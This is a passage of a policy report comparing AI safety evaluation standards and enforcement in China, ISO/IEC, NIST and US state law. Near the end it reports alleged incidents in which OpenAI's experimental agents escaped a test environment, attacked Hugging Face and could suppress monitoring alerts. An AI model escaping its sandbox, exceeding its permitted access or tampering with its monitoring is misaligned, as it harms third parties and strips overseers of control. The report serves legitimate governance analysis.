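The two standards overlap at the filing stage, because assessors following GB/T 45654 check that labels comply with national rules. After launch, services must also display their filing details. 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026), a notice about Beijing filings, reminds providers to show the model's name and filing number and to label generated content.

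### The enforcement record

The number of filings has grown quickly since August 2024, when it stood at 190. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 by the end of 2025, including 446 made that year. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026, with another 955 applications registered. The 497 new filings in the first ten months of 2026 exceed the total for all of 2025.

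These figures show that many companies go through the process, but not how demanding it is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. In May 2024, the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, about 45% of them filed. Bit Wise pointed out that the rest had not necessarily failed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to put them online.

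App stores do some of the enforcement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT because they lacked Chinese permits. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, quote the store's explanation, which relied on earlier rules about synthetic media. Huawei's store now checks apps for both filing and labels.

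The CAC began a larger enforcement campaign in April 2026. Its first phase targeted services that had not filed or registered, weak safety filters, data poisoning (planting harmful or misleading material in training data) and missing labels. By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, according to 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). They had also taken down nine open datasets. In Zhejiang, officials directed companies to improve how their models judged meaning and to rerun safety tests more often, which is close to what the standard specifies.

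The second phase targeted people's misuse of AI, such as spreading false information or impersonating others. By 2 September, it had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, and removed 5.61 million pieces of content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

Enforcement is therefore real and extensive, but it is hard to tell from the totals how much of it concerns safety testing. The CAC did not break down the 14,000 products by violation, so an unfiled chatbot and an app with a missing label could each count as one. 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) gives examples, but it partly conceals the offenders' names and omits the amounts of the fines. Several platforms hosted AI agents that produced pornographic or other material harmful to minors, and platforms that refused to correct the problem faced warnings, fines, removal or closure.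 Neither phase's announcement describes a penalty for missing one of the standard's pass marks.

Article 21 of the Interim Measures has regulators apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. The Measures set no fines of their own. Where those other laws don't cover a violation, regulators can warn or publicly criticise a provider or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. For a large AI company, losing permission to operate would probably matter far more than a fine.

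### Do companies comply?

There is little public evidence on how many filed services still meet the standard's pass marks after launch. The filing totals and campaign figures don't measure this. Finding out would require repeated outside tests of those services, using the standard's own methods.

CSET (2025) doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while rushing to develop new models. Its 2026 translation of GB/T 45654 repeats this concern about the stricter measures. These are informed judgements in introductory notes, and CSET did not test any services. CSET also observed that the final texts of two related standards, on data annotation and training data, were still not public in December 2025, eight months after China issued them.

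*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), collects observations from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese frontier laboratories "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than an independent research priority". Developers followed the government's rules and already considered them burdensome. Several people argued that US chip restrictions left laboratories with fewer resources for safety testing. This argument serves companies that want the chips, but it could still be true.

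Graylin's account is based on conversations rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many laboratories behave this way. It fits the design of the system, which rewards companies for passing but offers little for going further. Contacts close to the regulators also told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The contacts described little attention to weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

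If that is right, the list of 31 risks matters a great deal, because companies may test little beyond it. MiniMax is one exception. In the first phase of the CAC's campaign, Xinhuanet credited the company with blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also has the expertise to evaluate frontier models. But in the same Asia Society report, Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to other companies' models before launch, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve those models.

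## How do ANSI, ISO and NIST produce AI evaluation standards?

In China, the regulator that grants permission to launch a chatbot also guides the committee that writes the tests. The United States and the international system split standards work among several bodies, none of which can stop a company from launching a model. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write standards but writes none itself. ISO and the IEC publish international standards that countries vote on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government measurement institute that publishes voluntary guidance and supplies drafts and experts to the standards committees.

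### ANSI polices the procedure

Five engineering societies and three government departments founded ANSI's predecessor in 1918. ANSI is a private nonprofit organisation, and the bodies it accredits include the IEEE and ASTM International. An accredited body can ask ANSI to designate its document an American National Standard. To qualify, it has to follow a rulebook called the *ANSI Essential Requirements*:

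- **Openness.** Anyone whom the standard directly and materially affects may take part, without having to join the organisation first.
- **Balance.** The developer sorts voters into interest groups, such as producers and users. For a safety standard, no group should normally hold more than a third of the seats.
- **Consensus.** More than a simple majority must agree.
- **Response to objections.** The developer must try to resolve each objection and reply to the objector in writing. It then shows the unresolved objections to the voters, who may change their votes.
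- **Appeal.** Anyone affected can challenge a breach of procedure.

Under a common voting rule, a draft passes if a majority of members return ballots and at least two thirds of the yes-or-no votes are yes. Suppose 15 members of a 24-member committee return ballots, with eight voting yes, four voting no and three abstaining. The draft passes with the support of a third of the committee. The four opponents cannot block it, but they must receive a written answer to their objections.

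ANSI then checks whether the developer followed the rules. It does not judge whether the standard is technically any good.

ANSI also represents the United States at ISO. For AI, it relies on a committee run by INCITS, an accredited developer of information technology standards, to work out the American position.

### One country, one vote

ISO has one member per country, such as ANSI for the United States and SAC for China. Companies and universities have no vote, so they have to persuade their national body. Companies still have plenty of influence, because the national bodies appoint experts to the working groups that write the standards, and many of those experts work in industry. In a working group, they speak for themselves rather than for their country.

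AI standards come mainly from SC 42, a subcommittee of ISO and the IEC's joint committee for information technology. SC 42 is the international counterpart of China's SC42. Countries join it either as participating members, which must vote, or as observers.

The *ISO/IEC Directives*, the two organisations' common rulebook, take a standard through these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
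|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project, normally over 12 weeks | Two thirds of participating members voting, plus experts from at least four of them (five in a committee with 17 or more) |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a working draft | The group considers the draft ready |
| Committee | Members comment for 8 to 16 weeks; the committee can skip this stage | Consensus; in case of doubt, two thirds of participating members voting can suffice |
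| Enquiry | All national members can vote and comment for 12 weeks | At least two thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on the final text for 8 weeks; a draft that needs no technical changes after the enquiry skips this stage | Same as for the enquiry |
| Publication | ISO and the IEC publish the standard | No further vote |

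Abstentions do not count in these votes. There is also an optional preliminary stage for subjects that are not yet ready for a proposal.

When a project starts, the committee picks a development track of 18, 24 or 36 months to publication. These are targets, and actual times can differ. The votes and comment periods in the table take 40 to 48 weeks if a project goes through all of them, so an 18-month track leaves little time for writing unless the committee skips a stage or starts with a good draft.

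ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part" of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Opponents have a right to be heard, but they have no veto because consensus "need not imply unanimity". The committee's leaders judge whether opposition is sustained and comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and a national body that disagrees with their judgment can appeal.

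### Four invented ballots

The made-up votes below show how the two thresholds at the enquiry stage interact. "Other countries" are national members that do not participate in the committee.

| Ballot | Participating members | Other countries | Yes among participating members | No among all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 yes, 6 no | 2 yes, 2 no | 80% | 24% | Passes |
| B | 24 yes, 6 no | 1 yes, 5 no | 80% | 31% | Fails |
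| C | 21 yes, 9 no | None | 70% | 30% | Fails |
| D | 21 yes, 6 no | None | 78% | 22% | Passes |

In ballot B, the draft fails because of negative votes from countries that did none of the work, even though four fifths of the participating members support it. In ballot C, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but still fails. If only participating members vote, the limit on negative votes is the stricter requirement, so a draft effectively needs three quarters in favour.

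Ballot D is the same as ballot C, except that three of the nine countries that voted no gave no technical reasons. The rules discard such votes, so a government that dislikes a standard for political reasons also needs a technical objection for its no vote to count. The committee can revise a failed draft and put it to another vote.

A proposal can win the vote and still fail because too few countries offer experts to work on it. Suppose a committee has 30 participating members, and 14 vote for a new project, 6 vote against and 10 abstain. The project has 70% of the votes cast, but a committee of that size also needs at least five countries to offer experts. If only four do, the project does not start. This could constrain AI evaluation standards, because few people know how to test frontier models and most of them have other work to do.

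Committees can also publish documents that are less than full standards. A technical specification needs two thirds of participating members' votes and skips the wider enquiry, so it suits a subject that is still changing. A technical report needs only a simple majority, but it can contain only information, not requirements. China's guidance documents serve a similar purpose.

### What SC 42 has written about testing

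SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It is a management standard rather than a test of AI models, and it covers how an organisation sets its AI policy, assesses risks, assigns responsibility and corrects mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls, and an organisation must justify leaving any of them out.

One of these controls concerns testing. The organisation has to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI system, and specify criteria for doing so. The company chooses those criteria. An auditor can check that they exist and that staff applied them, but if the company decided that refusing half of all harmful requests was good enough, ISO/IEC 42001 contains no number to contradict it. (A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against it.)

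The ISO/IEC 42119 series is about testing itself. Its parts differ a good deal in how close they come to a model:

- **Part 2**, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of testing AI systems. It adapts an older series on software testing and helps a team plan and organise its tests. It is a guide to the testing process and supplies no set of harmful prompts.
- **Part 3** covers the analysis used in verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and suits its intended purpose.
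- **Part 7** is about red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find out how it fails.
- **Part 8** deals with assessing the quality of generative AI systems that take text prompts and answer in text. It includes benchmarking and red teaming.

Parts 7 and 8 come closest to a chatbot safety test, and both were still in development in 2025. Even when complete, a red-teaming standard would mostly cover how to plan an attack and report the results. How many successful attacks are too many is a separate decision, and dozens of countries may find it hard to agree on it.

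SC 42 does have an older document on measuring models directly. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, explains how to assess systems that sort things into categories, such as spam filters. It concerns classification accuracy, so a model could score very well and still be dangerous.

### NIST: guidance without a vote

NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and is not a regulator. It can publish a document without a committee vote, although it usually asks for public comment first. Its staff also sit on standards committees.

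NIST's first major document on AI safety was the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which Congress had asked for. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", it tells organisations to choose suitable metrics and to test systems before deployment and regularly afterwards, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with about 200 suggested actions. The framework is still in use but now mostly serves as background to more specific work. Although it is voluntary, it is still subject to politics. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

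More recent guidance explains how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026, with a 60-day comment period. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that software gives to a model and scores. The draft describes three steps: setting objectives and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

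AI 800-3, a companion NIST document on statistics, recommends that evaluators state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. If an AI model refuses a prompt in 18 of 20 repeated runs, the evaluator's statistical assumptions determine what they can infer about the next thousand prompts.

A third draft leaves even more to the user. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the "TEVV-Athlon", a four-stage method that an organisation uses to design its own testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) instead of relying on a one-size-fits-all test. NIST says the result is a set of "events" and tools that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. That is sensible for a hospital choosing software for its own wards, but much less useful to a regulator, who cannot compare scores from two developers that each build their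 own TEVV-Athlon.

### Zero drafts

NIST is also trying to speed up the formal standards committees. In March 2025 it started a pilot project to write "zero drafts", texts that a committee can use as a starting point. The first two subjects were AI testing and the documentation of models and datasets.

The process begins with an outline. NIST (2025) published one for the draft on testing and invited comments by 12 September 2025. The outline proposed a general framework for designing tests for particular systems, intended to fit with existing and future ISO/IEC testing standards. After several rounds of drafting and comments, NIST would give the final text to a private-sector standards body as a proposal for a voluntary consensus standard.

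Starting from a zero draft could save a good part of the preparatory stage, when a working group would otherwise write its own text from scratch. It also lets people comment who could never afford to send someone to committee meetings for two years. It doesn't shorten the votes, and the committee may rewrite or reject the text. ISO and IEC rules also provide a fast track, which lets a participating member submit an existing standard straight to the enquiry stage. If an American body adopted a zero draft as a standard first, ANSI could try to submit it this way.

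The zero drafts also combine state direction with consensus. A government institute chooses the subject and writes the first text, which shapes the later debate, but the private body decides whether to adopt it.

A 2026 report published by NIST lists testing methods and metrics among the subjects that urgently need standards. It also outlines a way to check whether an existing AI standard achieves its goals, which standards bodies seldom do.

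### From AISI to CAISSI

Much of the US government's work on evaluating frontier models takes place in one NIST centre. The Commerce Department announced it as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

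The latest change almost certainly follows from the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order required all federal departments to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence". NIST revised its main AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. The centre's new name was in use by 28 October. In NIST's documents, "SI" therefore means what others call AI, not a system more intelligent than people, which is the usual sense of superintelligence.

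The centre's tasks changed much less than its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists work on voluntary standards, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI is also supposed to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" and oppose burdensome foreign regulation. The United States has only one vote among many at ISO, so it would have to achieve dominance by supplying the best drafts and the most experts. The zero drafts would help it do that.

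Unlike ISO and ANSI, the centre tests models. In 2026, as CAISI, it evaluated two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so the centre could test them without the developers' cooperation. To test a closed American model before release, it needs the developer's agreement.

Outside companies also contribute tests. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It is meant to help government agencies judge models' chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, Kelley (2026) reported in July that another part of NIST will grade models on exclusive data through a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. If developers cannot see the data beforehand, they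 cannot train on it, as they can with the question banks they write themselves under the Chinese system.

### Measuring how much a model helps

The centre's newest draft is about uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do, which is a harder question than whether the model refuses. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced SP 2400-801 on 24 November 2026. In safety work, the main concern is whether a model helps someone build a weapon or attack a computer system when they could not have done so without it. A model may answer dangerous questions at length and provide no uplift, because the answers are wrong or could have been found with a search engine.

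Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people complete a task. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) examines the methodological problems of these studies. In a simple randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups work on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, one with the internet and a model, the other with the internet alone. Uplift is the first group's success rate minus the second's.

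Suppose each group has 100 people, and 30 succeed with the model compared with 20 without it. The estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the result is consistent with the model giving no help or a great deal of help. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval narrows to roughly 4 to 16 points. A trial of that size is expensive, and developers may have released a better model by the time it ends.

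Guidance on uplift has to address more than sample size. Trials with novices are weak evidence of what a trained chemist could do with the same model. A control group without AI is hard to set up, because search engines now include it and participants given only the internet still have access to it. If the stand-in task is much easier than the real one, a model may appear to give more help than it would give an actual attacker.

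NIST is taking comments on SP 2400-801, part of the new SP 2400 series, for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. Another draft in the series, on the terminology of attacks on AI systems, is open for comments until 18 December 2026, and NIST (2026) says it should inform other standards. The uplift guidance could also inform other standards, but it could become an ISO standard only if a national body or committee proposed it and found enough countries willing to send experts.

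## How can a voluntary standard become binding in the United States?

NIST guidance and ISO standards are voluntary, but in the United States either can become binding if a federal agency writes it into a regulation or contract, or if a company commits to it under a state law that makes such commitments enforceable. A court can also use either one to judge what a careful company would have done. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so most binding rules for frontier models come from the states.

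### The federal preference for private standards

Under the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, federal agencies should use consensus standards instead of writing their own. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) explains how agencies should apply this rule in regulation, procurement and other programmes. An agency may depart from the rule where a consensus standard would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical".

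"Impractical" is a broad term here and includes cases where the consensus standard would not meet the agency's needs, would be inefficient, or would be less useful than another standard. The agency decides this itself, but must explain its reasons to OMB through NIST. The Act had OMB summarise these explanations for Congress every year (Federal Register, 1998).

If no suitable consensus standard exists, the agency can write its own, ask a standards body to develop one, or use one that an industry group wrote outside the formal consensus process. AI evaluation is close to this situation, since ISO and the IEC were still working on their red-teaming standard in 2025. An agency buying a chatbot could probably justify putting its own safety test in the contract.

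The Circular also gives preference to performance standards, which state the result a product must achieve and let the maker decide how. A performance standard for a chatbot might set a maximum rate of harmful answers without telling developers how to train the model. The agency would still have to specify the test method, including who or what judges the answers. The Office of Management and Budget has no general preference between a supplier's own declaration and outside certification as evidence that a product meets a standard.

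The Act and the Circular help an agency choose a standard when it already has authority to regulate something or money to buy it. They give the agency no new powers, so they do not let NIST or any other federal agency order a developer to test a frontier model.

### What SB 53 requires

California has gone further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

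*California SB 53* (2025, full text in AGORA) covers any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have more duties.

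SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, by a model without meaningful human oversight
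- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

This is almost the reverse of China's GB/T 45654, which lists 31 risks, including pornography and defamation, but does not name weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review at least once a year; publish and justify material changes within 30 days |
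| Publish a transparency report on each new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments and the results | Before or at release |
| Send the state a summary of risk assessments on internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

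The reports on internal use and incidents go to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation, and they can go to court to enforce that protection.

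The safety framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and security for unreleased models. The first of the ten is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

That wording is weak because it requires a developer to describe its approach to incorporating standards, but does not name a standard or require the developer to adopt one. A company could presumably write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001 for management and relies on its own tests for everything else.

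SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its framework once it has published it. If the developer commits in its framework to following NIST's guidance on uplift studies, ignoring that guidance violates state law, although the guidance remains voluntary for everyone else.

SB 53 has a similar mechanism for incident reporting. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are roughly as strict as the state's, or stricter. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. After that, failing to follow the document violates SB 53, even if the document is only guidance.

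SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers. They go up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A start-up with little revenue that trained a frontier model would be legally required to publish a transparency report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so, which makes these duties close to unenforceable, at least under this law.

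### Bound to a test it wrote itself

Suppose two large developers want to know whether their models help novices make a weapon. In its framework, Company A promises to run a trial with 400 people in each group and to hold back the model if the estimated uplift exceeds five percentage points. Company B promises in its framework that its safety team will "consider relevant evidence". Both companies then run a trial with 100 people in each group, find an uplift of 10 percentage points, and release their models.

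Company A has broken its framework twice and could face a penalty. Company B has probably complied, since its team did consider the evidence. The two models might be equally dangerous, but the company with the more demanding framework is more likely to be penalized. Any competent lawyer would therefore advise the next developer to write a vague framework.

Company A could also have changed its threshold. SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but does not say that the new threshold must be as strict as the old one. And even if the Attorney General won, $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a company starts to count as large. (The cap is per violation, so much would depend on how a court counted them.)

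China's system has a related weakness, since developers there also write their own test questions. But TC260 decides which risks the questions must cover and recommends a pass mark, whereas in California the developer decides how to test for catastrophic risks and how much risk is acceptable.

A reasonable argument for this design begins with the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026). Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may expose society to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime. Because companies have much of the expertise, the law leaves them to design their risk management and publish information about it, while public bodies check what they say.

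The text of SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It has developers submit summaries, lets them redact trade secrets and security information from what they publish, and does not give the state a general right to test a model. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to work out how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

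Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic and another OpenAI. Their firsthand knowledge of the field makes their advice on implementation more useful, though readers may want to consider possible conflicts of interest for the two who joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Other states and Congress

Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, it has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

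New York's law kept California's requirements for a published framework and incident reports, but made some of the terms stricter. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 that she had signed the state's RAISE Act, the deadline for reporting an incident was 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The maximum fine was $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state also planned an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, which has long experience supervising companies.

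Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, contained a similar defence.

The Texas defence rewards companies for following a voluntary document without requiring them to. It does little for safety evaluations of frontier models, though, because NIST's profile suggests actions but sets no pass marks. A company and a prosecutor could argue at length about what "substantially complies" means. The Texas law also refers to the most recent version of the profile, so the defence changes whenever NIST revises it, whereas a federal regulation that cites a standard is tied to one edition. This keeps the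 law up to date, but it also allows political edits to the profile to alter the defence.

A federal law could pre-empt, or override, all these state laws, and SB 53 explicitly does not apply where that happens. In November 2025, California's Attorney General joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposing a pre-emption provision in a defence bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The following month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order does not by itself cancel a state law.

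A comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress in mid-November 2026, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Until Congress passes a bill, developers have to plan for several state laws with different deadlines.

### A government test that developers can decline

The federal government has a safety test for frontier models, but the test is secret and voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, partly addresses the ability of AI models to carry out cyberattacks.

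The order gave a group of agencies, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls this section the order's most consequential for AI developers. The agencies also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

The NSA's director then decides which models qualify. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) lists the officials the director must consult, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

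A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. An unsigned draft of the order would have asked for 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

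In the United States, the state controls the standard at least as tightly as in China. Government agencies choose the subject, write the test, set the threshold and apply it, and companies do not see the draft. But the developer can refuse to take part and still release the model. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that the section does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". In China, by contrast, the standard for public chatbots is published and officially voluntary, but filing is compulsory.

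Some critics doubt that the American system is entirely voluntary. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objects that a developer cannot refuse the label "covered frontier model". The NSA applies the label using "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", and it does not have to tell the developer the result.

Koopman is right about the label, but it probably matters less for an unreleased model. The NSA can test a public model at any time, but to test a closed model before release it would normally need the developer's help, as NIST's evaluation centre does. The larger worry is that government buyers or insurers could start to use the label, by asking whether the developer of a covered model gave the NSA access. Refusing access could then become expensive.

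The White House said on 3 August that the voluntary AI testing framework was finished. An official told reporters that the agencies had met their deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the government had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework.

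The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the role of the NSA's director, who both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may escape the label, and no qualified outsider could catch the mistake. The Federation also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and recommends bringing in independent assessors.

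Secrecy does have advantages. A realistic hacking benchmark may contain working attack techniques or vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed. Publishing the threshold could show foreign governments what American agencies consider dangerous. Secrecy also keeps developers from training on the questions, as it does for the exclusive data on NIST's new evaluation platform.

These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to hide how the agencies score a model, how often they repeat a test, or how many models they have examined. An outside reviewer with a security clearance could check whatever stays secret without publishing it.

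### What authorities have enforced

SB 53's own penalties have played little visible part so far. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A watchdog cannot sue for the penalties itself, so its claim can lead to penalties only if the Attorney General sues.

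The most important case began in July 2026, when experimental AI agents escaped from OpenAI's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI later admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests.

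By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but does not mention SB 53. This does not entirely rule out reliance on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

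The Hugging Face attack, a break-in at another company, might not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Such an incident generally has to involve death or injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that tamper with their own monitoring come closer to qualifying. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's case also refers to agents inside OpenAI that could suppress monitoring alerts.

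The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only the civil penalty for a breach of a developer's safety duties.

Part of the case nevertheless concerns the same kind of failure that SB 53 punishes. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, then did not follow its own policies. If a court agrees that this misled customers, a company's public promises about safety tests could become enforceable through ordinary consumer protection law. That would apply to companies of any size, including those too small for SB 53's fines, and would give them all another reason to promise less.

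OpenAI pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the incident, and replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The tug owner who lost in 1932 could have made the same argument about radios. If the whole industry runs dangerous tests with weak safeguards, a court may conclude that the whole industry is careless. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, gives some evidence of common practice, reporting that the evaluation organisation METR told Congress that many frontier companies mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or try to restrain them through prompts.

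The dispute over evidence shows that investigating after an accident is much harder than checking a model before launch. The complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described some of the incidents in general terms. A Chinese provincial office can ask for test accounts and withhold the filing number until it gets them, while California has to persuade a judge to compel more evidence. But China's filing rules would not have covered the Hugging Face incident either, because OpenAI was testing its models internally.

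Other states have relied on general laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 on ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. At least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT, especially to children, before California filed its case. After the July attack, 15 states demanded more information from the company, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

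California had already used another kind of leverage on OpenAI, which began as a charity. When the company restructured in 2025, the Attorney General investigated the plan and negotiated over it for a year and a half. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) says that the state secured concessions on the use of charitable assets and on prioritizing safety. Regulators could hardly use this method on the rest of the industry, because most AI developers were never charities.

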